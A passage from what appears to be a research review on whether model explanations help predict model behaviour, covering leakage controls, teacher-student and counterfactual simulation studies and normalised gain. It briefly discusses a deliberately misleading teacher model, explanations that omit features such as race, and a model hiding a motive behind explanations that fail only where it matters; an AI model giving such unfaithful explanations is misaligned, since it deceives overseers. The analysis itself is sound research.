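Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy is 60 percent on questions alone, 61 percent with neutral text, 74 percent with shuffled rationales and 78 percent with the real ones. The rationales' vocabulary would then probably contribute about 13 points and their argument only 4. Shuffling leaves the answer's words in place, so the 13 points could be mostly leakage, and an answer-only condition would still be necessary.

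The 533 empty CoS-E rationales in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* are a rough natural control. A network trained with a rationale on every question scored 58.0 percent with these empty rationales, but only 48.2 percent on the full test set when it received none. Empty text thus appears to raise accuracy by almost 10 points, but by only 1 point when the baseline is the 57.0 percent scored by a network trained on questions alone. The empty rationales cover less than half of the test set, so differences in difficulty may affect both figures. Still, the result suggests that a removal gap can be large even when the rationales contain no information.

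One remedy is to leave rationales out of most training examples. When 30 percent of the examples included rationales, the network's accuracy was 53.1 percent without rationales, 56.7 percent with empty ones and 77.4 percent with the full mix. The apparent benefit of empty text shrank to less than 4 points, while real rationales still raised accuracy by 24 points.

Control text raises the same training problem as rationales. A predictor trained on real rationales may rely on a rationale from another item and answer incorrectly. The control would then score below the question-only baseline, making the real rationales look better than they are. Training a separate predictor on the control text avoids this, because that predictor can learn to ignore the text. It is also useful to test the first predictor on the control text, to see how readily it follows a bad rationale.

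Swapped rationales need particular care on e-SNLI because a phrase such as "You can not infer" still signals the neutral label after a swap. A random swap will therefore sometimes leak the correct label and otherwise suggest a wrong one. Reporting the two cases separately would show how much of the gap comes from wording alone.

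## What if explanations are shown only during training?

All the scores described so far let the predictor read the rationale for the question it has to answer. Pruthi and colleagues show explanations only while the predictor is learning, then test it on new inputs without explanations. They call the task model the teacher and the predictor the student.

Their analogy is graduate admissions. An applicant can study past applications and decisions to work out what a committee wants. If the committee had also explained those decisions, the applicant should be better at predicting its future ones. For a model, the score is

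score = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without)

where A is the share of new inputs on which the student gives the same answer as the teacher. Gold labels play no part when the teacher is a model.

When explanations are shown only during training, they can't leak the answers to test inputs. Stating the answer during training shouldn't help much, since every training example already includes it. Explanations raise the score only if they teach the student something about the teacher that applies to other inputs. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" would not raise the score unless it helped the student with questions about something other than hamburgers.

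An explanation could still score well by listing all the teacher's weights, which the student could copy. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only forms of explanation that people can understand and by using students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

### Getting explanations into the student

Simply adding explanations to the training input would work badly because the student would learn to depend on text that is missing at test time. This happened to the network that Yao and colleagues trained on ECQA rationales.

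The students of Pruthi and colleagues never read explanations as input. Their explanations are highlighted words, which enter training in one of three ways:

- Attention regularisation penalises the student when its attention, the weight it gives to each word, differs from the highlights.
- Multitask learning trains the student to predict which words are highlighted as well as the teacher's answer.
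- Attention alignment, used only for question answering, links a phrase in the question to the phrase in the passage that refers to the same thing, such as "mabel" and "Mabel Pines".

The researchers first tested highlights and answers from people, with BERT-base as the student. The table shows the gain over a student trained on the same number of examples without highlights, measured by accuracy for film reviews and F1 for question answering.

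| Task and method | Smallest training set | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (600, 900, 1,200 examples) | | | |
| Attention regularisation | +6.0 | +4.1 | +2.9 |
| Multitask learning | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Questions (500, 1,500, 2,500 examples) | | | |
| Attention alignment | +8.4 | +5.9 | +5.0 |
| Attention regularisation | +2.3 | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Multitask learning | +0.8 | −1.0 | +0.2 |

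With 600 reviews, the same human highlights raise accuracy by 6 points or not at all, depending on how they are used in training. When the researchers randomly removed highlights, students trained with attention regularisation became less accurate as more were removed, with a correlation of −0.72. The score therefore reflects at least this crude kind of quality.

The largest gains mostly shrink as the number of training examples grows. With highlights from a question-answering model, attention alignment added 7.9 points at 250 examples, 2.9 at 4,000 and nothing at 16,000. A student with enough examples can learn the teacher's behaviour without explanations, so a score of zero may only mean that the training set was large. The value of explanations can also be measured by how many examples they save. A student trained on 600 highlighted reviews reached 81.5 percent accuracy, about the same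 as the 81.1 percent it reached with 1,200 plain ones.

### Seven ways of highlighting

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT-base network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven methods of finding the words that influenced it. Four use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input: gradient norm, gradient × input, integrated gradients and layer conductance. DeepLIFT compares the input with a neutral reference, LIME fits a simple model to the teacher's outputs on altered texts, and the seventh method uses the teacher's attention. Each method highlighted the 10 percent of words it ranked highest.

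Random and trivial highlights served as controls. Random highlights contain no information about the teacher. Trivial highlights mark the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one, so they encode only the teacher's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives its predictor highlighted words as input and argues that these contain no additional information that could leak the answer. The trivial highlights are a counterexample, because the choice of words can reveal the answer even when every word comes from the input.

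The table shows how often the students agreed with the teacher, in percent. BiLSTM is an older and simpler type of network.

| Highlights | BERT-base, attention regularisation, 1,000 examples | BERT-base, multitask, 8,000 | BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 | BiLSTM, multitask, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
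| LIME | 91.3 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention was the best method overall, followed by integrated gradients. Attention highlights also helped the BiLSTM student, which has no attention mechanism, so their advantage doesn't come only from suiting attention regularisation.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations don't beat the control without explanations. That holds for most of their students, but the BiLSTM student with 4,000 examples gained 6.3 points from trivial highlights and 4.7 from random ones. Random highlights contain no information about the teacher, so that 4.7-point gain must come from the extra training task or from chance. Attention explanations gave this student 7.0 points, only 2.3 more than random highlights did. Withholding explanations at test time prevents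 leakage, but a random control is still needed to show that the content of the explanations caused the gain.

Some evidence suggests that the attention highlights taught the student about this particular teacher as well as about film reviews in general. The teacher was right on 93.5 percent of reviews, so a student that was always right would agree with it only that often. With 2,000 examples and attention regularisation, agreement rose from 92.6 percent to 95.2 percent. To reach 95.2 percent, the student must have reproduced at least a quarter of the teacher's mistakes. But this student had the same architecture as the teacher, which may have made the mistakes easier to copy.

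### How stable is the ranking?

Changing technical settings such as the learning rate barely affected the ranking of the methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.95. Changing the student or how it used the highlights affected the ranking more. Across all 21 pairs of set-ups, the correlation averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.28 to 0.89. On average, then, two set-ups put about three out of four pairs of methods in the same order. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over varied students, training methods and amounts of data.

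They also tried the design on 30 crowd workers. Each worker saw 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's answers for 20 without. Half of the reviews were ones the teacher had misjudged, so that workers couldn't succeed just by judging the sentiment. Accuracy was 68 percent after LIME highlights, 69 percent after attention highlights and 75 percent after random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to overturn the ranking from the automated students, but it doesn't support applying that ranking to people.

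### Training the explainer

If student success measures the quality of explanations, an explainer can learn to increase that success. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) introduces a version of this called Scaffold-Maximizing Training, or SMaT. The explainer produces highlights from a weighted mix of the teacher's attention heads, the separate attention mechanisms inside the network. The explainer learns only the weights of the mix, and the teacher doesn't change.

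Training has two loops. In the inner loop, the student learns by reducing

student loss = mismatch with the teacher's answers + β × mismatch with the explainer's highlights

In the outer loop, the student predicts the teacher's answers without explanations. The explainer's weights are then updated in the direction that would have made the student's last training step more effective. Training a new student for every update would be too slow, so the student trains for only one step before the explainer is updated again. The baseline without an explainer sets β to zero.

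Fernandes and colleagues tested SMaT on film reviews, CIFAR-100 images, and a task in which the teacher scores translation quality. They also tested five fixed explainers, which don't learn from the student. The table gives the median of five training runs, with the range of the middle three in brackets. The first two tasks use percentage agreement with the teacher, and the third uses correlation with the teacher's scores.

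| Task and examples | No explainer | Best fixed explainer | SMaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 500 | 81.7 (81.2–81.8) | 84.8 (84.8–84.9) | 91.5 (91.4–91.6) |
| Reviews, 1,000 | 83.4 (83.4–83.6) | 85.7 (85.7–86.2) | 92.6 (92.3–92.8) |
| Reviews, 2,000 | 84.8 (84.8–84.9) | 91.5 (91.4–91.6) | 92.8 (92.8–93.1) |
| Images, 2,250 | 81.2 (81.0–81.3) | 82.5 (82.5–82.6) | 83.1 (82.8–83.3) |
| Images, 9,000 | 85.2 (85.2–85.3) | 85.9 (85.8–85.9) | 86.0 (85.7–86.4) |
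| Translations, 2,100 | 0.746 (0.737–0.753) | 0.812 (0.796–0.813) | 0.816 (0.810–0.818) |
| Translations, 8,400 | 0.789 (0.786–0.796) | 0.864 (0.841–0.866) | 0.856 (0.851–0.869) |

On reviews, SMaT's advantage over no explainer is far larger than the spread between runs, and a SMaT student with 500 examples easily beats an unaided one with 2,000. On images and translations, a fixed explainer gives most of the same gain, and at the largest training sizes it is indistinguishable from SMaT. The best fixed explainer changes from row to row, so someone choosing one in advance might do worse.

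The comparison isn't entirely even, because in the outer loop the explainer learns from answers from the teacher that the unaided student doesn't get. The formula for this loop also averages over the test set. If the same examples are used for the final score, the gains are somewhat inflated, although the explainer for the reviews has only 48 weights and so can't memorise much.

These results also depend heavily on technical choices. Integrated gradients helped most of Pruthi and colleagues' students, but here it lowered agreement on reviews from 83.4 to 81.8 percent with 1,000 examples. Fernandes and colleagues suggest this may be because they used scores for all words instead of selecting the top few. On translations, replacing the function that turns the explainer's weights into proportions reduced SMaT's result from 0.863 to 0.744, below the 0.772 of the student without an explainer.

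SMaT's highlights were also more plausible. On a set of film reviews with human highlights, SMaT ranked a word that people had marked above an unmarked one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best fixed explainer. Three volunteers who compared explanations of images also ranked SMaT first. They judged which explanation resembled their own reasoning, so their rankings aren't evidence that the highlights help people predict the model.

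### From highlights to free text

Pruthi and colleagues compared only explanations of the same form and left generated rationales to later work. Hong and Roth (2026) apply the design to generated rationales in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Their teachers are language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Both students use the same 3-billion-parameter model and have to write an answer and an explanation, but only one is trained on the teacher's explanations. At test time, they see a new question and its passage. The table shows the gain from training on explanations, in points of exact match with the teacher's answers.

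| Explanation used in training | Llama 3 8B as teacher | Mistral 7B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +15.3 | +3.3 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Influential words and sentences, rewritten fluently | −0.7 | 0.0 |

Reasoning was by far the best option with Llama as the teacher, but slightly worse than a later explanation with Mistral. The 1-point difference for Mistral may be noise, since there are no results from repeated training runs. The 15-point gain for Llama is less likely to be noise, but without a control that uses mismatched reasoning, it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the reasoning's content.

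The highlighted sentences did much better when a language model read them while predicting, with gains of 16.9 points for Llama and 9.9 for Mistral. An explanation can thus help a model that reads it while predicting without teaching a student anything it can use once the explanation is gone. Hong and Roth compare the two kinds of score across teachers, but each of their correlations uses only six values, two for each teacher.

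Many more studies train small models on rationales to improve accuracy on gold labels. The target is different, but these experiments help explain where a training gain comes from. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained students to write the answer before the rationale, so the rationale couldn't influence the answer at test time. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points across three students and three datasets, and by 7.1 points when the researchers shuffled the words of the rationales. A few well-chosen words worked as well as full rationales, but words chosen by a simple measure of similarity helped little. The students apparently learned which concepts connect a question to its answer, without needing a coherent argument.

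*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses rationales only in training. Average scores on seven language tasks rose by 0.6 to 4.2 points across four models. More than half of the 4.2-point gain came from COPA, a task about causes and effects, where accuracy rose from 72.2 to 89.2 percent. A control trained to write out the correct label without a rationale did better on COPA, at 91.4 percent, but rationales beat it by 3.1 points over all seven tasks for the same model. Mismatched rationales did much worse than none. Xu and colleagues ran each setting only once.

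Training on rationales can also do harm. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* reports that it sometimes lowers performance, depending on task difficulty. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), a deliberately misleading teacher reduced a student's accuracy to chance.

Researchers have also begun training models to write better explanations, as SMaT does for highlights. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) penalizes steps to which the student assigns low probability given only the question and the earlier steps. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes simulatability on related inputs as a training objective. Its predictor reads the explanation, so the score doesn't require the predictor to have learned anything in advance.

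### One score for a whole dataset

The teacher and student design can't be used to judge whether a particular rationale is good. It scores a method of producing explanations over a whole training set, and removing one rationale from a thousand would usually change the result by less than the variation between training runs. It also gives no credit to a rationale that correctly explains an unusual case but applies to no other case.

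*Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual rationales by how well the student can produce the correct answer when given each one. It uses this score, along with checks on accuracy and diversity, to select rationales for training, and reports an average improvement of 4.6 percent with fewer rationales. But the student reads the rationale during scoring, so leakage can again raise the score.

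## Do explanations help predict answers to new inputs?

A predictor can read an explanation at test time without it revealing the target, as long as the target is the answer to a different question. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input and the task model's answer and explanation, then predicts the task model's answer to a counterfactual input, which is a changed version of the original. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The target is the model's actual answer about penguins, whether or not that answer is true.

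### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to test whether free-text explanations help predict a model's answers to new inputs. (Their lead author is not the Chen of REV.) They wanted to avoid leakage, and they thought it tedious for people to read an explanation of every input to understand a model.

In their experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA and explained their answers. A language model then wrote ten related questions for each explanation. Crowd workers judged whether the original question, answer and explanation together implied an answer to each new question, and the researchers dropped the questions for which they implied nothing. Two scores describe the questions that remain:

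precision = share of questions on which the implied answer matches the model's actual answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

"Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more varied questions. Scoring explanations on precision alone would favour those that apply only to near copies of the original question.

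GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, with the explanation that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. It then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision was about 80 percent overall, and was little higher for explanations written before the answer than for those written after it. Precision also didn't correlate with plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make those explanations more useful for predicting the models' behaviour.

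Mayne and colleagues point out that Chen's group measured accuracy only with explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to the 80 percent.

Chen and colleagues tested whether precision falls when explanations are plainly bad by forcing a model to explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision dropped from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. This shows that precision can detect an explanation that doesn't match the model's answer, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary explanation adds. Precision also covers only part of the model's behaviour, since at most 59 percent of the generated StrategyQA questions passed the filter.

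### Summaries and medical advice

Even with a good explanation, people can't reliably predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into small units, such as "include the key event". Another news article counts as a test case if it contains everything the explanation mentions. Precision is the share of those units that appear in the model's summary of that article. For medical advice, the researchers separated the patient's details, which must appear in the new question, from the recommendations, which should appear in the new answer.

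| GPT-4 Turbo, judged by people | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News, explanation first | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News, explanation afterwards | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical, explanation first | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical, explanation afterwards | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models' explanations are better on tasks that need a skill than on tasks that need knowledge. For example, a model might advise a patient with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but give different advice if the patient also mentions a new high-caffeine supplement. An explanation of the first answer can't be expected to cover the second.

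The comparison is hard to interpret. Almost anyone would expect a news summary to include the key event, so the precision of 0.81 may owe little to the explanation, and there is again no baseline to check this against. The prompts also told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract, which raises their generality. On the medical task, GPT-4 Turbo split only 57 percent of the explanations into units correctly, compared with 96 percent for news. The human study covered just 15 explanations per task and method. The researchers consider their procedure less suited to medical advice.

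### Adding the baseline

Mayne and colleagues supply the missing baseline by subtracting the predictor's accuracy in the answer-only condition.

Their inputs come from seven datasets. Six are tables, and the researchers turned each row into a short description of a person. From these descriptions, the model must predict heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, whether an employee will leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, or whether a bank customer took out a deposit. The researchers paired each row with another from the same table that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. The researchers generated these scenarios themselves and paired those that had the same kinds of characters in different numbers. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

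The 18 task models, all released in 2025, came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five smaller or cheaper models predicted their answers, and the researchers averaged the five predictors' accuracy. Explanations raised this average for every task model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. On questions with a recorded correct answer, the task models were right only about 58 percent of the time, so always predicting the correct answer would have worked poorly.

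Much of the gain came from correcting one kind of error. Without explanations, the predictors expected the task model to change its answer too often. When it had kept its answer, they predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases, depending on the predictor, compared with 12 to 20 percent when they had explanations. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as explanations correcting a bias in the predictors. However, any text that argued for the original answer might make a predictor more likely to repeat it. For Qwen3-32B, this error fell from 38.8 to 20.4 percent. If the task models kept their answers on 65 percent of pairs, this drop alone would add 12 points to its accuracy, which is its entire gain. It would be useful to know how accurate a predictor would be if it always repeated the original answer.

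### Dividing by the room for improvement

To allow for high baselines, Mayne and colleagues divide the gap by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (Acc with − Acc without) / (1 − Acc without)

The denominator is the error rate without explanations. If E₀ and E₁ are the error rates without and with explanations, the formula becomes (E₀ − E₁)/E₀, the proportional reduction in errors. In the earlier example of 200 questions, rationales cut errors from 60 to 44, so the normalised gain is 16/60, or 27 percent. This gain is lower than the share of original errors that the rationales corrected, because 10 of the 44 remaining errors were new.

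Normalising can reverse a ranking:

| | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations A | 60 | 70 | 10 | 25 |
| Explanations B | 90 | 95 | 5 | 50 |

A led to twice as many additional correct predictions as B, but B removed half of the remaining errors and A only a quarter. The raw gain is the better measure of how many more predictions will be right. For comparing explanations across tasks of different difficulty, the normalised gain is better, provided that a point gained when accuracy is already high is worth more.

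Reversals also occur in the published results:

| Task model | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 10.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 |

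GPT-5 nano has a higher raw gain than GPT-5.2 but a lower normalised gain, and the order of the two Gemini models also reverses between the two measures. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the order within each pair is uncertain. The lowest and highest normalised gains in the table, 11.0 and 36.5 percent, are also the lowest and highest among all 18 models.

The normalised score becomes unstable when baseline accuracy is high. For example, if explanations A reduce the errors on 200 questions from 80 to 60, and explanations B reduce them from 20 to 10, they score 25 and 50 percent. Two more wrong predictions with each set of explanations would lower those scores to 22.5 and 40 percent. At a baseline of 99 percent, there are only two errors to remove, so a single question changes the score by 50 percentage points. At 100 percent, the score is undefined. The score also cannot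 exceed 100 percent but can fall far below −100 percent. Explanations that made every prediction wrong would score −150 percent from a baseline of 60 percent and −1,900 percent from a baseline of 95 percent. Mayne and colleagues' average baselines are between 64 and 75 percent, well below the range where these problems are severe.

The normalised gain still depends on the predictor, even after dividing by the room for improvement. Calculated from the published accuracies, it is about 34 percent for Qwen3-32B, the weakest predictor, and 23 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest. This comparison is rough because Gemini 3 Flash made far fewer predictions. Mayne and colleagues argue that such shifts matter less than whether the predictors rank the task models alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the five rankings was 0.75. The average rankings barely changed when the researchers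 left out one predictor at a time, with an agreement of 0.95.

Perfect prediction may also be impossible, because no explanation can make a task model fully predictable if it answers the same question differently on different runs. The researchers sampled repeated answers from two models and calculated the normalised gain of a predictor that always knew the most likely answer. This upper limit was 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains from the models' explanations were almost equal, at 35.6 percent for Qwen and 34.9 percent for Gemma, but they were 46 percent of the achievable gain for Qwen and 38 percent for Gemma.

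### When behaviour becomes easier to predict

The score can also fall because accuracy without the explanation rises. *Self-CTRL* describes training Llama 3.1 8B so that its stated rules for refusing requests match what it does. Explanation training changes the rules, and behaviour training changes the responses. As a test, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the relevant rule.

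The accuracies with the rule in this table are calculated from the other two columns, so they are approximate.

| | Accuracy without rule (%) | Accuracy with rule (%) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0 | 70.6 | −9 |
| After explanation training | 73.2 | 94.9 | 81 |
| After behaviour training | 78.5 | 72.3 | −29 |

After behaviour training, the predictor was slightly more accurate with the rule than before, but the score fell from −9 to −29 percent because the predictor's accuracy without the rule rose by 5.5 points. In a separate test, Gemini wrote requests that the model would refuse according to its rule. The model refused 36 percent of them before behaviour training and 62 percent after it, which suggests that the rules had not become worse.

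*Self-CTRL* attributes part of the fall in normalised gain to a "quirk" of a metric designed for models whose behaviour stays fixed. It adds that vague rules may have pushed the model towards generic safe behaviour that Gemini already expected, and that the model may not have followed its rules on new kinds of request. The last would be a real fault, but a lower normalised gain can't distinguish it from the other two. Anyone who uses the score to compare versions of a model therefore also needs to report accuracy with and without the explanations.

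### Explanations that mislead every predictor

In one driverless-car dilemma, the car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. A predictor that relied on the stated principle would wrongly predict that GPT-5.2 would drive on in the second case.

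Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B, 12.9 percent for Gemma 3 1B, and between 5.8 and 8.8 percent for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they list. But their definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may be pairs that nobody could predict, including pairs on which the task model itself is inconsistent. Counting only the cases where the explanation turned most predictors from right to wrong would give a better estimate of the harm.

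The researchers also looked for signs that models conceal social bias. On the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed between the two inputs, but not when race, sex or age did. In the cancer data, a change in radiation therapy raised the rate of these explanations by a factor of 1.83. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to put relevant considerations into words. In one income case, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status, even though its answer changed when those features did.

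Results also varied between datasets. The average normalised gain was 42.8 percent on diabetes but 6.0 percent on the car dilemmas, where all the Gemma models had negative scores, including −30.4 percent for Gemma 3 12B. The positive overall average would have misled a user who relied on it for this task.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

To test whether any plausible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors from both families.

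| Task models | Normalised gain, own explanations (%) | Normalised gain, other models' explanations (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | +4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | +2.7 |

Models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, and every difference was statistically significant. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, but GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the employee instead had more education and had been there longer, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right with the task model's own explanation and wrong with the other model's.

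Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from private reasoning that a model writes before its explanation, but the Gemma models don't write any and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, so private reasoning can't account for the whole advantage. This doesn't establish that the models inspect their own workings. A model that has learned to associate short tenure with leaving could use that association both to answer and to explain.

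Explanations from other models kept 88 to 95 percent of the normalised gain. Those models had no access to the task model's internal process, so roughly nine-tenths of the score requires no self-knowledge. That share could come from general reasoning about the task, or from making predictors less likely to expect a change.

### Highlighted sentences or reasoning?

Counterfactual simulation can compare explanations that otherwise have little in common. In addition to the student experiments described in the previous section, Hong and Roth had GPT-5 mini predict answers while reading explanations. For each changed input, they used another question about the same Wikipedia passage, which gave 1,204 pairs of questions.

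Some explanations were verbalised feature attributions. A program altered parts of the passage to find which sentence or word most influenced the answer, and a template turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on...". The others were rationales written by the task model. The table shows the gain, in points, in exact matches with the task model's answers.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
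|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Explanation after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attributions rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |

Reasoning did best, but the two kinds of explanation can't be clearly ranked, since highlighted sentences easily beat explanations written after the answer. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence mattered. Oddly, the explanations in the fourth row contain the whole highlighted sentence but scored much lower than the sentence alone. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the advantage of highlighted sentences for Llama shrank from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while reasoning still added 17.9.

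A more serious confound is that the predictor may not have seen the passage. Hong and Roth's description of the method says it did, but the prompts they reproduce contain only the questions, the original answer and, in one condition, the explanation. If the predictor never saw the passage, an explanation that quoted it supplied facts needed to answer the new question. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The predictor first guessed 1890. After reading an explanation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. Changing the question doesn't prevent leakage if the explanation also contains the answer to the new one.

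Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning while it predicted another model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models' answers. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part is specific to the model.

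### From prediction to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues treat the normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness. How well this works depends first on how much the changed inputs differ from the originals. Inputs that are too similar test little, while the explanation no longer applies to inputs that are too different. In a test with Qwen 3 32B, the normalised gain fell steadily as the maximum number of changed features rose from one to three to five. Scores from studies that allow different amounts of change are therefore not comparable.

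Some changed inputs also require knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen's group in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The predictor can follow the explanation's method of comparing weights and still fail because it doesn't know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, since checking every belief of the model would take too long. A prediction can then be wrong because of a difference in knowledge, even when nothing is wrong with the explanation.

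Keeping the changed input close to the original reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. For example, an explanation based on a patient's age may not indicate how a change in cholesterol would affect the model's prediction.

An explanation can help predict a model's behaviour without identifying its cause. Suppose a model uses job level to predict whether an employee will leave, but its explanation cites salary. Senior employees usually earn more, so the explanation will often lead to the right prediction of the model's answer. To expose the error, the test would need inputs in which senior employees don't earn more.

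Earlier methods edit one feature at a time, which can break the correlations between features. Mayne and colleagues object that the resulting inputs are sometimes absurd, such as an executive earning less than $3,000 a month or a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40, so they use real rows from the dataset instead. The objection is fair, because a model's response to an impossible patient is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. But real rows preserve the correlations that allow a wrong explanation to predict well. Adding plausible but uncommon cases, such as a junior employee with high pay, would make the test stricter.

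The evidence answers some other doubts better. Rewording the prompts for Qwen 3 32B left its normalised gain between 26.3 and 29.9 percent on three datasets. The gain was lower but still positive when predictors read the Qwen models' private reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users, perhaps because the reasoning was more than five times as long and its useful parts were harder to find. On a set of written questions about social stereotypes, for which a language model generated the changed inputs, the two models tested had gains of 9.4 and 2.9 percent. These checks make it unlikely that the positive result depends on one prompt or one source of questions, but they don't show whether the factors cited in an explanation caused the model's answer or were only correlated with it.

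Mayne and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks give models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. A model hiding a motive could give explanations that predict its behaviour well in ordinary cases and fail only where the motive matters, and a score averaged over ordinary cases would not reveal those failures.

Faithful explanations can score badly too. In one dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 said it was choosing arbitrarily because the task required a choice. If that was true, the explanation was fully faithful, but it would not help a predictor guess the model's next choice.

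## Do language-model predictors use the explanations?

Most recent experiments use language models as predictors because people are slow and expensive to test. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4o-mini more than 23,000 prompts, each asking for 20 predictions, at a cost of about $7. But a language model can often do the task model's job itself, so it can give a sensible answer without using the explanation.

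### Three phases

The task models in ConSim sort texts into classes, for example professional biographies by occupation. The explanations consist of concepts, which are directions in the task model's internal representation. Each concept comes with the words that activate it most strongly, such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The predictor works through three phases:

1. It reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a general explanation of which concepts matter for each class.
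2. It reads 20 example texts with the task model's answers, sometimes with an explanation of each answer.
3. It predicts the task model's answers to 20 new texts, without explanations.

As in the student experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, the explanations can't leak the answers to the test items. But here the predictor has to learn about the task model from a single prompt, without any training.

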